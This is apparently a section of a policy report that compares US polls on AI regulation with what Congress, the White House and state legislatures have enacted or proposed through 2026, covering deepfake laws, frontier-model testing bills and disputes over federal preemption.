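Most pollsters have asked about regulation in general. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults from its randomly recruited panel whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough (Gottfried, Anderson and Pasquini, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, 2025). UMass Amherst's *Views on DEI, Trans Rights, Higher Education, and AI* covers 1,000 respondents whom YouGov interviewed in April 2025. Quinnipiac University published *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* the same month.

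The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens. The center also surveyed 1,320 adults in the summer, most of them the same people. The most recent result is from Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator is a progressive polling project that also publishes advice on political messaging. The table gives the percentage holding each view.

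| Pollster and date | View | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2024 | More worried that government won't go far enough | 58 | 55 | 65 |
| UMass Amherst, April 2025 | Government should strictly regulate AI | 58 | 54 | 66 |
| Quinnipiac, April 2025 | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69 | 57 | 83 |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | Government has done too little | 65 | 53 | 77 |
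| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | Government has done too little | 68 | 58 | 80 |
| Navigator, October 2026 | Want more regulation | 66 | 61 | 74 |

In each of the other polls, majorities of both parties wanted more or stricter regulation without being briefed first. Pew and Annenberg also recruit their panels by random sampling, so the use of opt-in panels does not explain the bipartisan majority.

These majorities are smaller than PPC's, mostly because the pollsters offered a middle answer. In the UMass poll 24% neither agreed nor disagreed and 17% disagreed, so supporters made up 77% of those who took a side. Few respondents opposed regulation outright. In both Annenberg surveys 8% thought the government had done too much, and 12% told Navigator they wanted less regulation. Many of the people PPC counted as supporters would probably have chosen "about right" or "neither" if PPC had offered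 those answers, which fits the large number who rated its proposals "just tolerable".

The gap between the parties depends on the question. It was 22 to 26 points when pollsters asked, under a Republican president, whether the government was doing enough, and 10 to 13 points on the other questions. Part of the larger gap is probably because people were judging the administration. PPC asked what the rules should be, and its 2024 gaps on pre-testing, disclosure and the two proposed agencies were 12 to 14 points, close to the smaller gaps in the other polls.

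Distrust of the current regulators evidently doesn't turn many people against regulating AI. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. About six in ten also lacked confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. The distrust of government matches PPC's finding that the most convincing argument against pre-testing was the one about officials' bias. Democrats had become more skeptical of the government than Republicans were, yet in PPC's survey of the same month they were slightly more supportive of pre-testing and audits.

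### How much AI matters to voters

AI may still decide few votes. In October 2026, 21% of Navigator's respondents put AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to focus on. That was three times the share in December 2025, but 61% chose inflation and 41% health care. In a May and June poll of 3,008 registered voters, which Lakshya Jain reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues, though 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct.

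Voters express much more urgency when asked about AI regulation directly. In a Fox News poll, 40% called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% called it very urgent. People can easily call an issue urgent when they don't have to rank it against concerns such as food prices. PPC's majorities have the same limitation. They show which rules people would accept, but give little indication of whether anyone would punish a politician for ignoring them.

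Low importance also leaves opinion open to change, because many voters don't yet connect AI with a party. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better or worse than Donald Trump. On AI regulation, 22% in each party answered "about the same", compared with 6–7% on immigration. If the parties took opposite sides, the bipartisan majorities PPC found could shrink quickly.

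### Support for the specific proposals

Other polls also found support for testing AI systems, but they leave some doubt about who the public wants to run the tests. When Gallup asked who should test AI systems before release and allowed more than one answer, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company. In June 2026 the survey firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults about the most powerful systems. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reported 89% support for independent review before deployment and 80% support for letting the federal government block a risky system. PPC's 2024 proposal allowed either the government or an approved third party to run the tests. Its 81% support therefore includes people who would accept only one of them, and describing it as support for government testing overstates the result somewhat.

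The polls also differ in which AI programs they cover. Gallup asked about AI systems in general, and Verasight and the AI Policy Institute asked about the most advanced ones, whereas PPC asked about programs that make decisions about things like loans and hiring. Quinnipiac's respondents disliked AI in those roles, but they may have wanted a test, a ban or a human to check the decision.

Outside polling matches PPC's result more closely on the proposed federal agency. MediaPost's *Poll: Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reported in October that 74% of voters in a Harris poll for the Harvard Center for American Political Studies wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, the same share as in PPC's 2024 survey. Support looks weaker when people can choose among regulators. When Navigator asked respondents to pick the three they trusted most, 33% picked a new federal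 agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration, compared with 48% for independent experts. Many voters seem willing to have an agency even if they would prefer another solution.

International regulation got less support in an AI Policy Institute poll than in PPC's surveys. The institute asked about working with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI, and included the objection that China would carry on without restrictions. Support was 55% overall and 49% among Republicans, with 33% of Republicans opposed. In PPC's surveys, 77% favored an international agency in 2024 and 77% favored a treaty in 2026, with over 70% of Republicans in favor both times. The opposing argument shown to PPC's 2024 respondents was about national sovereignty. Bipartisan majority support for international rules may therefore depend on the question not mentioning China.

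The weapons treaty raises a similar doubt. Morning Consult (2026) polled 1,976 adults that February for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank affiliated with the Center for Data Innovation, which PPC cited as an opponent of regulation. Of these, 49% supported researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, and 21% supported deploying them. Most people therefore seem to agree with PPC's respondents that the US should not use such weapons. But PPC's short question, asked the same month, described a treaty against developing them as well, and 79% favored it. Some people might give up research only if other countries did too, or might not have noticed the word "development".

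The main evidence against PPC's results on deepfakes comes from FIRE, a free-speech group that lobbies against many restrictions on AI content. Morning Consult interviewed 2,005 registered voters for FIRE in May 2025. According to FIRE's *Americans worry about AI in politics*, 47% put protecting free speech in politics ahead of stopping deceptive content, even if that allowed some deceptive content, while 37% put stopping deceptive content first. The poll also found that 45% were extremely or very concerned that officials could abuse regulation of election-related AI content to suppress criticism.

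Yet 82% favored a ban on deepfakes in campaign ads when PPC asked without a briefing in 2026. Both results can be right, because FIRE asked about a general principle and PPC asked about a narrow practice that few people would defend. A voter might value free speech above stopping deception and still think that a campaign shouldn't fake a video of its opponent. But a real bill would have to define a deepfake, and opponents would argue that free speech matters more than stopping deception. PPC did present free-speech objections in 2024, and large majorities still favored labels as well as the ban, so support would probably withstand those arguments better than FIRE's results suggest.

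PPC remains the only source of results on the exact proposals for pre-testing, audits, labels and campaign ads, though its 2026 surveys found those majorities again without briefing respondents. The results on disclosing training data and banning the sharing of sexual deepfakes have not been checked even in this way. This hardly matters for sexual deepfakes, because support was so high, but the disclosure result is more doubtful. Disclosure had the lowest and least enthusiastic support of the nine proposals, so a different briefing could plausibly have produced a much smaller majority.

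## What US law has done since

By December 2026, Congress had passed only one of the nine proposals, the ban on sharing sexual deepfakes without consent. Several states have made AI companies disclose information or assess their own programs. But none of the best-known state laws includes the government test that 81% of PPC's respondents favored in 2024.

### How closely the survey followed real bills

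The Program for Public Consultation (PPC) took its proposals from real bills and public debates, but made some of them stricter. On a page for Voice of the People, Kull and colleagues trace the proposals for pre-testing, audits and disclosure to the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill by Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke. But in a footnote in its 2025 questionnaire, PPC describes the bill as requiring "impact assessments" and fixes for any problems they reveal.

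An impact assessment is a company's own study of how its program works and whom it might harm. Under Wyden's bill, the company would send a summary to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but it would not need the commission's approval to use the program. A lender that found bias could try to reduce it and then use the program without anyone outside the company agreeing that it had done enough. Under PPC's proposal, a company could not use a program that failed an outside test.

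The footnote also cites the European Union's AI Act, which requires a "conformity assessment" of high-risk AI. That is closer to pre-testing, because a company can't sell the program without an assessment, though the EU lets most companies do it themselves. Voters who want the stricter test would probably accept Wyden's bill as better than nothing, but PPC didn't ask them. The 2023 version of the bill never left committee. Wyden reintroduced it in 2025, and it has not become law.

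Kull and colleagues adapted the proposed federal agency from Senator Michael Bennet's Digital Platforms Commission Act, which would instead create a regulator for online platforms. That bill has not left committee either.

### Sexual deepfakes

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. It covers real images and deepfakes that a reasonable viewer could not tell from real ones. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent and the House by 409 to 2. President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025, though Kull and colleagues date the signing to July 2025.

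Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. For a deepfake of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended harm or caused it. PPC's proposal had no such condition, so it was broader than the law in that respect. The act goes further than the proposal by punishing threats to publish and putting duties on websites.

A website that hosts users' posts must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Free-speech groups warned that the deadline would push sites to delete lawful material without checking the complaint. PPC's respondents did not consider that problem, because the survey's version applied only to the people who share the images. Prosecutors could use the criminal provisions immediately, but the FTC could not enforce the removal rule until May 19, 2026, so there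 has been little time to see how it works.

The DEFIANCE Act would give victims a right to sue. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in July 2024, but the House let it lapse. The Senate passed it again in January 2026 and sent it back to the House.

### Campaign deepfakes and labels

The advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned the Federal Election Commission for a rule against deepfakes in campaign ads, though Kull and colleagues credit the commission with introducing the ban. The commission asked for public comments in 2023 but declined to write a rule in September 2024. Instead, it issued an interpretation saying that the existing ban on fraudulently speaking in an opponent's name applies whatever technology a campaign uses. Some deepfakes would break that ban, but many misleading ones would not.

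Senator Amy Klobuchar's Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act is still in committee, according to Kull and colleagues. They say it goes further than PPC's proposal because it would apply to anyone who distributes a deepfake of a candidate or official. It is also narrower, because PPC's ban would stop a campaign from faking any event, such as the collapse of a local bridge.

More than half the states have laws on election deepfakes. Some ban them for a period before an election, while others allow them if they are labeled. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two such laws in California. One required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, and it conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for their users' posts. The other restricted what people could distribute, and the judge found that it violated the First Amendment.

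Both laws covered much more than campaigns, so the rulings don't settle whether courts would uphold PPC's narrower ban. The ban would still face a serious challenge because it would restrict political speech and apply even to clearly labeled deepfakes.

Kull and colleagues list three federal labeling bills, none of which has left committee. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers of generative AI to embed a hidden marker in the images, video and audio their systems produce, and to give users the option of adding a visible label. PPC's respondents supported a label that viewers would always see. Under the California law, a viewer may see no disclosure unless the user added the label or someone checks for the marker.

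### Testing the most advanced models

In 2026 the federal debate turned to the most advanced general models, which were not the target of the tests and audits in PPC's survey. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order on these models. It directed agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities and a framework for developers to give the government early access to their models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), developers may provide access for up to 30 days but don't have to.

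*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that a draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days. The White House called off the signing after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and former White House AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against the draft overnight. Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to the Food and Drug Administration, as PPC did in its briefing. Both the draft and the final order ruled out any mandatory license or approval before release. The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

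Audits have got further in Congress, though only as a proposal. On July 23, 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four other House members introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes requirements for independent audits, risk-management plans and incident reports that vary with the developer's size. The largest developers would report serious incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to Capitol Releases. This official would do part of what PPC's proposed agency would do. But the audits concern catastrophic risks, so they would not cover a biased hiring program.

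House leaders referred the bill to committee the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Targeted News Service carried Trahan's summary of an updated version on November 19, when the full text of that version was still to come.

A Senate proposal came closer to giving the government the power to block a program. Klobuchar, Republican Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune were working on a bill that *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) described in September as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*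 (Stan, 2026) reported that the government could also block models it considered unsafe.

The senators soon disagreed over how far to go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). By September 29 the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether there would be a bill to introduce before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Meanwhile, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

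### What state laws require

States have passed more laws than Congress, but the main ones rely on disclosure and companies' own assessments.

| Law | What it covers | Government test or outside audit | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first enacted | AI in decisions such as hiring, lending and housing | Neither | Assess the program for discrimination and notify the people affected |
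| California's SB 53 | The most advanced general models | Neither | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| California's AB 2013 | Generative AI | Neither | Publish a summary of the training data |
| New York's RAISE Act | The most advanced general models | Neither | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents |

Colorado's law comes closest to the PPC proposal in the programs it targets. As enacted in 2024, it required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and gave people a way to appeal a harmful decision, with human review where feasible. The state attorney general could demand to see a company's assessment but did not have to approve it. Legislators later postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the US Justice Department joined the suit, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

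SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These developers must also publish a report on each new advanced model, including a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. New York's legislature originally went further and prohibited the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. The amended New York law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois legislators have also passed a bill on the safety of advanced models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

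California's AB 2013 is the closest match to any of PPC's proposals on decision-making AI, though it covers generative AI instead. PPC's disclosure proposal, the least popular of the nine, would let the government request a summary of the training data. AB 2013 is stricter in one way, because it requires companies to publish a summary.

### The dispute over preemption

Preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws, has been central to federal negotiations since 2025, but PPC did not ask about it. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Later that month the White House released its AI Action Plan, which could make states choose between enforcing their AI rules and receiving federal money, according to Government Technology's *Report Finds Bipartisan Agreement on Government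 AI Regulation*.

Republican leaders tried again to block state AI laws through the annual defense bill, but dropped the provision in December 2025 (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). On December 11, Trump signed an executive order directing the White House science office to recommend a federal law overriding state laws that conflict with the administration's AI policy (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). The order also set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court.

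An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs Congress or the courts to override one. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, makes this argument about executive orders and has contested every federal move toward preemption since that December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

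In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan proposed a compromise, the draft Great American AI Act. It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) in return for federal audits of the largest developers. States could still have regulated how people use AI. According to a document from Trahan's office cited by Your AI Reference (2026), this would have protected state rules on hiring or lending programs but not AB 2013. The sponsors turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act and narrowed its preemption.

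Supporters of light or uniform federal rules argue that dozens of different state laws would slow American companies and help China. Roll Call (2025) reported that Cruz's 2025 plan, which he called "light-touch", would prevent "burdensome" state rules and let companies apply for two-year waivers from some federal ones. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argues that small companies should spend time on new technology instead of red tape. Some Democrats also want a national standard. Representative Ted Lieu has asked the White House and the industry whether they would prefer rules from 17 states or from Congress, according to Axios.

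Defenders of state laws reply that Congress has little to offer in exchange. In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies asked for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits, as a minimum that states could exceed (ARI 2026). They warned against giving up strong state laws for weaker federal ones. ARI also objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

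The case for uniform national rules seems strongest for how companies build a model, since a company can't easily train a separate one for each state. It is weaker for hiring or insurance programs, because employers and insurers already follow different laws in different states. PPC's results don't settle the argument, because voters who favor a federal rule might still refuse to give up a state law to get it.

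Congress has not passed a law that generally preempts state AI laws. Democrats are set to control both chambers from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the election won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

### Why broad support has produced few federal laws

Members of Congress are more divided than the voters in PPC's surveys. The news outlet NOTUS found that lawmakers' views on AI now largely follow party lines, with Democrats wanting more guardrails and most Republicans preferring a hands-off approach. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump's opposition to regulation makes agreement harder.

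A few people can also stop a bill without a vote. Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, said in December 2024 that he and House Speaker Mike Johnson had agreed to pass AI legislation that year, but that Senate Republicans walked away after the election (Axios, 2024). Axios (2025) reported that Cruz also killed a bipartisan bill on AI innovation in 2024, and that its sponsor then waited for the new administration's plans before trying again.

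Combining popular rules with preemption of state laws creates more opponents. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed the June 2026 draft. Lobbying money is also a factor, and the report on the defense bill described a $150 million fight over state laws. Both sides are spending, so the fight is not simply between companies and the public. Members of Congress also risk little by ignoring the polls while few voters rank AI among their main concerns.

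The TAKE IT DOWN Act avoided most of these problems. The conduct it bans has identifiable victims, and the law creates no new power over how companies develop AI and does not require states to give up their own laws. Popularity alone can't explain why it passed, since the ban on deepfakes in campaign ads was almost as popular in both parties. But that ban would restrict political speech and the campaigns of the legislators voting on it.

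### Weapons and an international agency

The US government has moved away from both of PPC's international proposals. According to PPC's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, more than a hundred countries support a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but as of 2025 the United States did not. Russia, the United Kingdom, India, South Korea and Israel did not support one either. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than PPC's proposal, because commanders could exercise judgment when they deploy a weapon instead of each time it fires.

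UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an international AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Kull and colleagues report that nobody has drafted a treaty to create such an agency. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejects centralized international control of AI. A president who disagreed could open negotiations without Congress, but ratifying a treaty would require the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.
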